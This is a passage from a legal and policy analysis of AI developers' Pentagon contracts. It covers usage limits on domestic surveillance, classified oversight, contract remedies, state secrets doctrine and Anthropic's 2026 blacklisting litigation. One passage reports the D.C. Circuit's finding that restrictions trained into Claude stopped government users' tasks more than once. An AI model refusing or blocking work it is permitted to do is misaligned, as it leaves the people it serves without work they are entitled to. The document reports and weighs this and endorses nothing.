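| The people were Americans in the United States | Probably, from the addresses | The supervisor |
| The work covered several thousand people | Perhaps only when someone reads many requests together | An administrator with access to the platform's logs |
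| The Pentagon had bought the phone records from a broker | Not necessarily | The officials who manage the data, and perhaps the prime contractor |
| The purpose was to protect the base | Only if the analyst mentioned it | The supervisor |
| A lawyer had approved the analysis | Probably not | The lawyer and the supervisor |

Companies have an especially hard time seeing where the data came from. A file of phone locations can look the same whether the government bought it, demanded it from a phone company or collected it abroad, yet the law may treat each case differently. The government's purpose can be just as hard to establish, but the word "intentionally" in the contract may make a breach depend on that purpose.

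The type of clause therefore affects how much technical monitoring can achieve. If a contract simply forbade profiles of Americans, a classifier could look for them in the prompts and answers, though it would make mistakes. Under a compliance-based clause, it would have to find *unlawful* profiles, and the text alone often cannot show whether a profile is lawful. As a partial answer, Tillipman suggests treating any information about Americans that a model produces incidentally as an event requiring controls. A system could record those events without deciding what the analyst intended.

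### The company in the middle

A company has more trouble seeing how its model is used when users reach it through another company's product. Anthropic's usage policy bound the Pentagon's "platform partners", the companies through which the military used Claude. Michael also described the terms as part of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

In a product like Palantir's Maven, which the military uses to find and rank targets, the prime contractor typically connects the government's data to the model and may write much of the model's input text. The contractor may therefore know more than the developer about where the phone records came from, but it also has less reason to report a problem. The Pentagon is paying Palantir $1.3 billion for Maven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Whether Palantir would have to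 tell Anthropic about a breach depends on the two companies' commercial agreement, and even if it did, classification could prevent it from giving details.

OpenAI's models run in Maven too, but the company's February announcement does not discuss requests that arrive through another company's platform. Even if OpenAI's classifiers screen those requests, they may receive only what the platform passes on.

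### An executive's question about an operation

A company that cannot see how the military uses its model can still ask about it. In his memo on Anthropic, Michael complained that the company's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He later told the court that he was referring to a comment by one Anthropic executive to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. The court's order does not name the contractor or the operation.

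The order also leaves open whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

Michael still listed the question among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk, although asking a contractor is one of the few ways a company in Anthropic's position can check compliance. His concern is partly understandable, since commanders at war do not want to wonder whether a supplier will turn against a mission, and he said the contract clearly permitted this use. The district court refused to treat a vendor as a potential adversary for asking "probing questions". Other companies may still be reluctant to ask, since trade associations told the court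 that their members feared being treated as Anthropic was.

Michael also objected to an arrangement that would have given Anthropic more information. By his account, the company's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either of the two restrictions. Each call would have told Anthropic about a use that the Pentagon itself thought might violate a restriction. Michael saw this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". A commander in the middle of an attack would have good reason not to want to call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

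### The strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that it was probably an American-made Tomahawk. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". These reports do not establish that Claude was used in the strike on the school.

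Emily Chang asked Amodei about the strike in an interview for Bloomberg's *The Circuit*, which The Next Web reported on in June. Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. He said he thought Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision had been followed.

The Next Web fairly objected that Amodei could not know this if he did not know how the military had used the model. He may have been relying on a general understanding that people approve the targets Maven suggests, but he could not infer from that what happened that day. His admission that he did not know is more convincing because it fits the court's undisputed findings, though it is also convenient for a company whose product may have contributed to a disaster.

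Even with better access to the prompts, the company could not have told from a log how carefully an officer had considered a target before approving it. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that at such speeds human approval could become a "rubber stamp".

### What a cleared employee may pass on

OpenAI's cleared staff could in principle notice things that a classifier would miss. Suppose an engineer helping the command with its software comes across the protesters' profiles and thinks they breach the contract. Because the profiles are marked Secret, the engineer may discuss them only with cleared colleagues who need to know, which excludes a chief executive, company lawyer or board member without clearance. Leaving out the names would not help if the remaining details were still classified.

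A company can hold a facility clearance without clearing its whole leadership. The federal rules for contractors that handle classified information require clearances for a few people, including the senior manager responsible for the facility and its security officer. The company can formally exclude other executives and directors from access.

The Pentagon briefs AI companies on some of its work. The Intercept found that the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements allowed for "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". The stated purpose was to help the companies develop their technology. The briefings did not entitle a company to investigate a suspected breach, and the Pentagon could choose what to include.

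The engineer could tell an uncleared manager that there was a problem with the contract, as long as saying so did not reveal classified information. A cleared manager or the security officer could then ask the Pentagon to let a company lawyer see the material. The request would alert the Pentagon to the complaint, and the Pentagon would decide whether the lawyer needed to know. The engineer could also go to an inspector general or Congress, but OpenAI's leaders might never learn the outcome.

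OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard, but its announcement does not explain how their concerns would reach the people who could end the contract. A board without clearances might have to decide whether to give up a major customer based on the word of a colleague who could not describe the evidence. The company could make this easier by obtaining clearances for its general counsel and a few directors in advance. If it then wanted to sue, the same federal rules would bar it from sharing classified information with lawyers hired for the lawsuit unless the agency that controls the information, in this case the Pentagon, allowed it.

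## Can the company take the government to court over a breach?

Suppose OpenAI's general counsel has a clearance, the Pentagon lets an outside lawyer see the file, and both lawyers conclude that the protesters' profiles breach the March ban on domestic surveillance. OpenAI could then sue, because the Pentagon made its promise to OpenAI. But a contractor that sues the US government can usually win only money, and OpenAI would want a court order requiring the command to stop. The government could also keep the profiles out of the case.

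### Who may sue

A contract claim belongs to the parties who made the contract. This gives some value even to a clause that only restates the law, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). OpenAI generally could not go to court to defend other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could argue that the Pentagon broke its contract with OpenAI by violating the Fourth Amendment.

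A developer whose model reaches the military only through a prime contractor is in a weaker position than one that contracts directly with the government. The Contract Disputes Act of 1978, which governs most disputes over federal contracts, gives the right to bring a claim to the company that signed with the government. A subcontractor usually has to persuade the prime contractor to bring the claim for it, and the prime contractor may not want to sue a major customer. The developer could instead sue the prime contractor for breaking their private agreement. Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Pentagon and also supplied its model through Palantir's Maven, so before suing over an analyst's use of the model in Maven, it would have to work out which agreement covered that use.

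The protesters have more at stake than either company. Contract law sometimes lets outsiders enforce a promise made for their benefit, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011) makes this difficult when the promise only repeats a statute. Drug manufacturers had signed standard agreements with the federal health department that capped the prices they charged clinics for the poor. Santa Clara County, which ran some of those clinics, sued nine manufacturers for overcharging. The statute gave clinics no right to sue, so the county relied on the agreements, which named clinics as the recipients of the discounts. The court ruled against the county, reasoning that because the agreements only recorded a promise to obey the statute, a suit to enforce them was "in essence a suit to enforce the statute itself."

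The law also barred the health department from revealing the prices that clinics needed to prove an overcharge. The court took this as a further sign that Congress did not want clinics to sue. A government lawyer could make a similar argument about the protesters, who have no clearance to see their own profiles.

The protesters' lawyer could answer that the drug agreements were forms with no negotiable terms, while OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated theirs. The March sentences may also forbid more than the law does, and the court stressed that the county had not relied on any duty found only in the contract. The court left open whether an agency could agree to let outsiders sue. But a court would look for evidence that the parties intended to allow such suits, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the Pentagon meant to let any American under surveillance sue it for breach.

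### A court that mostly awards money

*Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims* (McDowell, 2022) sets out the steps for bringing a claim under an ordinary procurement contract. The company first submits its claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. Under this process, OpenAI would first have to ask a Pentagon official to rule that the Pentagon had breached the contract. If the company disagrees with the officer's decision, it can appeal to an agency board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears only cases against the United States. The board or court considers the claim afresh, and the losing side can then appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

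The duty to keep working during a dispute makes sense for a shipyard that disagrees with the Navy about an invoice, since the Navy still needs the ship. But the same duty would require an AI company to keep supplying a model it believed the government was misusing. Under general contract principles, a serious enough breach by one side can release the other from its duties, but a company that stopped work for that reason would risk a judge ruling against it, perhaps years later.

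The limit on remedies comes from sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Dorsey's *Contract and Grant Terminations* (2025) explains that Congress consented to certain claims for money in the Tucker Act, which lets the Court of Federal Claims hear cases founded on "any express or implied contract with the United States". The court has no general power to order an agency to do something or to stop. The boards have the same limit. Mondaq's *And the OsCDAr Goes to* describes a security company that asked a board to suspend the cancellation of its contract and in effect reinstate it, but the board held that it had no jurisdiction. If a contractor cannot get an order restoring its own contract, OpenAI is unlikely to get one deleting the protesters' profiles.

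Ordinary federal district courts can issue such orders against agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but they generally turn away a case that is really about a contract. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) shows that courts are still working out which cases those are. A federal court in Illinois recently kept jurisdiction over a challenge to the government's termination of grants. OpenAI could try to stay in district court by arguing that its case rests on the Fourth Amendment, but it would then be asserting the protesters' rights, and a court would probably say it was the wrong plaintiff.

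Even a claim for money is difficult, because contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the analyst had never written the profiles, OpenAI would have about as much money as it has now, or slightly less if it charges by use. OpenAI could argue that customers left when they heard about the profiles, but it would have to show how many left for that reason and that the loss was foreseeable. If the profiles stayed secret, no customers would have left because of them.

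OpenAI could instead ask for what a licence to make the profiles would have cost, but that is hard to calculate when the company says it would not have sold one. The most likely award is a token sum, which would come with a ruling that the Pentagon had broken its promise. OpenAI might value that ruling more than the money.

### Other transaction agreements

OTs, the form the Pentagon used for its 2025 AI awards, are legally binding, but much of this procedure does not apply to them. The Pentagon's use of OTs grew from 496 actions in fiscal year 2017 to 4,391 in fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

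The Contract Disputes Act covers only procurement contracts, so McDowell considers where a company could bring a dispute over an other transaction agreement (OT). McDowell identifies the Court of Federal Claims, under the Tucker Act, as the remaining option after ruling out the other forums. The boards of contract appeals could help only if both sides agreed to use the boards' alternative procedures, such as mediation. District courts can hear contract claims against the government only up to $10,000, and OTs are usually worth far more.

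Even there, the company must show that the agreement or some other source of law entitles it to money. Courts normally presume this for a contract, but have refused to do so for some looser arrangements, such as certain grants. McDowell thinks that most OTs resemble ordinary contracts and that the court should hear disputes over them. If a judge disagreed about a particular OT, the company could be left in what McDowell calls a "jurisdictional black hole". The company could avoid this risk by negotiating a clause that provides for money damages. But the government uses OTs partly to attract companies that are new to federal contracting, which may not know to ask for such a clause.

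One long lawsuit suggests that a company may be able to sue for breach of an OT. Spectre, a small company, had a type of OT with NASA under which the space agency would supply sensors and the knowledge to make them, according to a summary of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Spectre Corporation v. United States* (2017). Spectre sued, saying that NASA had delivered very little. In 2017 the court refused to dismiss the case. This was the first time it had held that a company could seek damages for breach of an OT, according to Morrison Foerster's *Court of Federal Claims Asserts Jurisdiction Over OTA Claim* (2017). But the court assumed that the agreement counted as a contract under the Tucker Act, because neither side had argued otherwise.

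Spectre sought more than $47 million, including $45 million in expected profits. It lost in August 2025, nine years after filing the case, as Morrison Foerster's *Other Transactions vs. Procurement Contracts* (2025) reported. It appealed, but the two sides agreed to drop the appeal that December, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Spectre Corp. v. United States* (2025). The appeals court therefore never ruled on whether the case belonged in the claims court.

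The claims court has been clearer about disputes over who should receive an OT. In *Raytheon v. United States* (February 2025), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims called itself the "de facto forum" for those challenges. The court relied on a different part of the Tucker Act from the one that covers breach claims, so the decision does not settle where a company can sue for breach. An AI company with an OT could probably get a hearing for a money claim, but the government could first dispute whether the court has jurisdiction.

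The freedom to negotiate can also help a vendor. For example, an OT might let a company suspend service during a dispute, which the ordinary rules usually prevent. But it could not let the claims court grant the company an injunction, because only Congress can give a court power over the United States.

### Ending the agreement

Tillipman points out that OpenAI's right to end its agreement depends on notice, cure and dispute terms that the company has not disclosed. A cure clause gives the party at fault time to fix the breach. If the agreement has one, the command might delete the profiles within the deadline and say it had cured the breach, even though its officers had already read them.

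Termination would also require OpenAI to withdraw its models from everyone the agreement covers, including people who use them to schedule repairs or translate documents. By then the misuse would already have happened. The military might not accept the withdrawal. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude. If Anthropic tried to make them stop using it, the administration planned to use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

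Who physically controls the model also matters. OpenAI may be able to cut off access to its cloud service. If Anthropic had ended its agreement, the Pentagon would have lost the right to use Claude but could still have run the copies it held.

A company's threat to end its contract can still influence the government while its model is hard to replace. That influence may not last long, since the Pentagon needed only about seven months to replace Anthropic's models in most of their classified work.

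The government can usually end a procurement contract whenever it likes, which is called termination for convenience. It then owes the company its costs and a profit on the work already done, but not the profit the company expected from the rest. A company has a better claim if the government uses this power in bad faith. PubKGroup's *COFC Holds that USAID Contractors Properly Pleaded Breach of Contract* reports that the claims court let such a claim by contractors for the US foreign aid agency proceed, and confirmed that a company can recover breach damages as well as termination costs for an improper termination. If the Pentagon dropped OpenAI for complaining about the profiles, OpenAI might therefore recover more for the lost contract than for the misuse, because it could put a figure on the lost business. The Pentagon can also punish a supplier beyond a single contract, as it did with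 Anthropic.

### Evidence the government may withhold

To win a claim for breach, OpenAI must prove what the analyst did. The government can obstruct this by invoking the state secrets privilege, which took its modern form in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

On 6 October 1948, an engine caught fire on an Air Force B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused because the plane had been on "a highly secret mission", but offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to hand over the report so that the court could decide whether it contained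 secrets. When the Air Force refused, the judge treated its negligence as proved and awarded damages.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision and set out a procedure that courts still use:

1. The government makes the claim. A private party can neither claim the privilege nor waive it.
2. The head of the department that controls the information must make the claim formally, after considering the matter personally.
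3. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The judge should probe further when the other side badly needs the evidence.
4. If the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the evidence stays out, however much the other side needs it.

At the third step, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even in private, if the circumstances alone show a reasonable danger. The Supreme Court did not read the accident report. It thought the report probably mentioned the secret equipment, and that the widows could have tried to prove their case by questioning the survivors. The widows later settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

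The Air Force eventually declassified the report, which contained no secrets but showed signs of negligence, according to the ABA Journal. The victims' families went back to court and accused Air Force officials of lying in their sworn statements. The government denied any fraud (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004). A federal appeals court rejected the families' case in 2005, reasoning that the officials might have meant to protect details of the B-29 itself, not just the equipment on board.

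That is a possible reading of what the officials wrote, but the Supreme Court upheld the privilege because it expected the report to describe secret equipment, and the report did not. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the court had at least two better options, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security*. It could have ruled for the widows or had a judge read the report in private. A private reading would have burdened the government very little and would have exposed the mistake.

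In OpenAI's case, the defence secretary would say that the profiles could reveal what the command knows about threats to its bases and how it uses AI to find those threats. A judge might well accept this without reading the profiles. The privilege would also cover what OpenAI's own engineer saw on the network, because it protects the information no matter who holds it. Suing a prime contractor would not avoid the problem, since the government could intervene in that case and claim the privilege there.

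### Contracts that are themselves secret

Courts will not hear cases over some agreements. William Lloyd's estate claimed that President Abraham Lincoln had hired him in July 1861 to spy behind Confederate lines for $200 a month, and that the government had not paid him in full. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court refused to enforce the contract. The Court said both sides must have understood that their lips "were to be for ever sealed" about the arrangement. A lawsuit would break that understanding simply by revealing that the contract existed.

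In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the rule, now called the Totten bar. A former diplomat and his wife said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War in return for a promise of lifelong support. When the husband later lost his job, the CIA refused to resume payments. A lower court was willing to let the case proceed and deal with secret evidence as it came up, but the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed it. The Court reasoned that even a small risk of exposure might scare off future spies, and that people could extract settlements by threatening to sue. Justice John Paul Stevens added that Congress could change the rule.

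The Totten bar should not stop OpenAI from suing over an agreement that both sides have announced. The bar mainly protects the secrecy of a relationship, and OpenAI discloses its relationship with the Pentagon on its website. In Tenet v. Doe, the Supreme Court contrasted a couple who said they had spied for the CIA with people the CIA admits employing, who can bring discrimination claims against it. The bar might still apply to a secret side agreement, such as an unannounced contract to supply OpenAI's models to the NSA.

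*Tenet* also relies on a 1981 case that is less favorable to OpenAI. An environmental law required the Navy to study the effects of storing nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii if it proposed to store them there. For security reasons, the Navy could neither confirm nor deny that it had proposed this, so the Supreme Court held that whether it had obeyed the law was "beyond judicial scrutiny". The site and the law were public, and only the decisive fact was secret. OpenAI's situation is similar, because its agreement is public but whether the command used its model to profile protesters is not.

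### The aircraft the Navy cancelled

The closest precedent for a company in OpenAI's position is *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw), a case about a stealth aircraft. The Supreme Court had to decide what happens when secrecy prevents a contractor from defending itself.

In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12 Avenger, a carrier-based stealth aircraft, for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years behind and were spending $120 million to $150 million a month. They offered to absorb a $1.5 billion loss if the Navy would reimburse their costs instead of paying a fixed price. The Navy instead terminated the contract for default in January 1991. By then the companies had spent $3.88 billion and the Navy had paid them $2.68 billion. The Navy demanded the return of about $1.35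 billion it had paid for work it had never accepted.

The companies argued that the government was responsible for the delay. Under a doctrine called superior knowledge, the government may not withhold information that is vital to a contractor's work and hard to find elsewhere. The Air Force already had two stealth aircraft, the B-2 and the F-117A, and the companies said it should have shared what it knew about building them. To prove this, they had to find out what the Air Force knew, which was among the military's most closely guarded secrets.

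To make a trial possible, the government gave ten members of the companies' legal team access to the two programs and let four of them see even the most sensitive parts. But in March 1993, a former Navy official answering questions from both sides' lawyers revealed secrets that neither team had permission to know. Copies of the transcript circulated for a month before security officials noticed. Another such disclosure followed in July. The Air Force warned that even innocent-looking questions could expose secret programs, and the claims court ended the inquiry. The judge found that both sides could have made a persuasive case about superior knowledge, but that with so many facts hidden any ruling "would be a sham".

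The case went on for years. The claims court awarded the companies $1.2 billion in 1996, but the Federal Circuit overturned the award. Later rulings found the companies in default without considering their main defense. The government therefore stood to recover its $1.35 billion while secrecy kept the companies from presenting that defense.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that result. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that when secrecy prevents a court from deciding a plausible defence to a claim, "neither party can obtain judicial relief." Each side kept the money and property it had on the day the companies sued, an outcome Scalia called "rough, very rough, equity". The companies did not have to repay the $1.35 billion, and they did not get the $1.2 billion.

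The ruling protects a contractor only if unprivileged evidence supports a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win if the other side offered no answer. If the government has two separate grounds for declaring a default and secrecy affects only one, the court can still decide the other. The Supreme Court also sent back the question of whether the government had any duty to share highly classified knowledge. The companies settled in 2014, 23 years after the Navy cancelled the plane.

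### What the A-12 ruling would mean for an AI company

If OpenAI sued over the protesters' profiles, the ruling would probably help the Pentagon. Without the profiles or the engineer's testimony, OpenAI might have only the contract and perhaps an unclassified invoice from the data broker. These documents would not prove that anyone had used a model to track Americans, so OpenAI would lose.

The claim might fail even with better evidence, such as an unclassified email describing the profiles. The Pentagon could reply that the analyst was responding to a specific threat to the base, and that it could not explain the threat without revealing secrets. Scalia reasoned that a court should not decide a claim if secrecy prevents it from deciding the defence. In the A-12 case that protected the contractor, because the government was demanding money. Here it would protect the Pentagon, which would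 keep the profiles while OpenAI kept its fees. Leaving both sides where they are can be roughly fair in a dispute about money, but in this case it would let the surveillance continue.

A company is better placed if it stops service and waits for the government to sue than if it sues first. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Pentagon has paid OpenAI $60 million and owes another $10 million for the last quarter. OpenAI cuts off access because of the profiles. The Pentagon terminates for default and demands $25 million, the extra cost of bringing in a competitor at short notice. OpenAI answers that the Pentagon broke the contract first. Much would then depend on what OpenAI could prove without classified evidence.

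| What happens to OpenAI's defence | The $60 million already paid | The $10 million bill | The $25 million demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI proves a serious breach without secret evidence | OpenAI keeps it | The Pentagon pays | OpenAI owes nothing |
| OpenAI makes a prima facie case, but secrecy prevents a full trial | OpenAI keeps it | The Pentagon probably keeps the money | OpenAI owes nothing |
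| OpenAI cannot make even a prima facie case | OpenAI probably keeps it | The Pentagon probably deducts it from its demand | OpenAI probably owes the rest |

The difference between the last two rows could be worth millions, and OpenAI might struggle to avoid falling into the last one. The A-12 companies built their case over years of litigation, during which the government gave their lawyers access to secret programs. An AI company might have to rely on a witness who could not legally describe what they had seen.

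Scalia suggested that contractors plan for this by negotiating how much the government pays and when. A company that collects its fees in advance has less to lose if a court later leaves both sides where they are. Advance payment protects the company's income but not the people in the profiles.

The government worried that contractors would invent defences to force it to choose between revealing secrets and losing money. Scalia replied that defence companies would be deterred from such misconduct by their desire for future contracts. The same incentive would discourage an AI company from raising a genuine defence.

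### When a classified dispute can go ahead

Courts can still resolve some disputes over classified work. They can often decide whether a vendor delivered on time or whether the government paid its bills without learning anything about a mission. Even in the A-12 case, the claims court held a six-week trial on whether the companies had defaulted. This can also work for AI. In Anthropic's lawsuit over its blacklisting, the district court ruled on how the Pentagon had treated the company without naming the operation that an Anthropic executive had asked about.

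The government also has reasons not to claim the privilege. The defence secretary has to consider the matter personally, and the Supreme Court has warned officials not to invoke the privilege lightly. When the government is seeking money, it may lose the case by claiming the privilege, as the Navy did at a cost of $1.35 billion. The Pentagon might prefer to give a few of OpenAI's lawyers security clearances and argue in a closed courtroom.

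But the A-12 case also shows why officials distrust that solution. Two leaks occurred even though the lawyers had been cleared, and neither seems to have been deliberate. Claiming the privilege can also reveal information. Scalia noted that the government kept claiming it after giving the companies' lawyers access to the B-2 and F-117A programs, which suggested that there were other secret stealth programs. The A-12 leaks give reason to believe officials who say that a document is too dangerous to disclose, even though the B-29 report gives reason to doubt them. A judge who does not read the document has little way of telling whether they are right.

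OpenAI's best lawsuit might be over the meaning of the contract rather than the profiles. Under the CDA, a contractor can ask the contracting officer to interpret a contract term, then challenge the answer in the claims court without seeking money. OpenAI could ask whether the March ban covers the analysis of location records that the Pentagon has lawfully bought. If the officer said no, a judge could settle the disagreement from the contract and the negotiation record, with little or no secret evidence. OpenAI would first have to convince the judge that the dispute was not hypothetical, and the Pentagon might say that nobody was analysing such records. A favourable ruling would make it much harder for the command's lawyer to approve the next set of profiles, though it would not prove that the command had profiled anyone.

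The company may be able to ask the Court of Federal Claims to rule on what the contract means without claiming money, but this depends on the type of agreement. The court's power to make such rulings comes largely from the Contract Disputes Act, which does not cover "other transaction" agreements (OTs). If OpenAI's agreement is an OT, the company may first have to show that the Pentagon owes it money.

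## What happened to a company that insisted on its own limits?

Before suing over the protesters' profiles, OpenAI would have to consider how the Pentagon might react. The best available evidence is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which had only refused to give up its two restrictions and had not accused the Pentagon of breaking any promise. The day after the refusal, the president ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products.

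### From ultimatum to blacklist

Anthropic brought two cases, one before Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and one before the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
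| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announces that Anthropic is a "supply chain risk" and forbids military contractors to do any business with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs formal designations under two statutes |
| 9 March | Anthropic files both cases |
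| 26 March | Judge Lin temporarily blocks the two announcements and one designation |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then threatened either to blacklist the company or to use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin thought it made little sense to treat the same company as both indispensable and a likely saboteur. The Pentagon could answer that both threats addressed the same problem, its dependence on a supplier whose terms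 it did not accept. But that does not explain why Under Secretary Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designations, to say that the two sides were "very close here".

Hegseth's announcement went further than the law he later cited. The statutes let the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of certain government systems, but they do not let it forbid an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude for payroll. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department conceded in court that the designation before Judge Lin did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It also accepted that they could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon security system.

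The announcements still had quick effects. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if fully enforced, would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The company prepared those estimates to persuade a court, and Judge Lin's March order prevented much of the loss.

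### Two statutes and two results

The two cases reached opposite results partly because Hegseth had used two statutes with different definitions of a supply chain risk.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
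| Court | Judge Lin's | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". By the time of her ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. It had also dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could reach into models the military was already using. That left only the Pentagon's statement that it did not trust the company, which Judge Lin held was not enough. She also held that Hegseth had skipped required steps.

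Judge Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo listed an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The Pentagon replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the government had said in another filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, whatever the contract allowed. If that was the fear, she reasoned, Anthropic could not have avoided the blacklist by signing. The Pentagon could fairly respond that it started to worry because Anthropic refused.

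Judge Lin also held that the government had violated due process by penalizing Anthropic before giving it a chance to respond. She did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and her ruling described it as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for excluding Claude under section 4713. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into its models, and those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The majority also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an operation abroad. It said the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and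 intended". Judge Lin had viewed the same episode as only one executive's question to a contractor.

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning at length, which rests on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a prototype agreement in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

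The timing fits either explanation. The Pentagon had tolerated both Anthropic's advocacy and the two restrictions for two years, and the open quarrel and the final refusal came within days of each other. Judge Lin had stronger evidence of punishment than the D.C. Circuit did because she was also reviewing the ban on all business with military contractors, which did little to secure military systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

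The majority found that Anthropic had received due process because it got prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards. Section 4713 allows the Pentagon to act first when it faces an urgent threat to national security. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, gives some support to the claim of urgency. That claim is harder to reconcile with the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude, or with Michael's belief that a deal was close. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it.

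### How an open restriction can count as "manipulation"

Anthropic argued that Congress wrote section 4713 to stop hostile states and other bad actors, not an American company that published its terms. The majority disagreed, saying that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association, sets out the definitions the majority relied on. To "manipulate" means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" means "to decline to grant or allow". Neither requires bad intent or secrecy. Under these definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is controlling how the model operates and declining to allow some uses.

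The text gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, although the older statute used "an adversary". It also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which would be unnecessary if every item already required malice.

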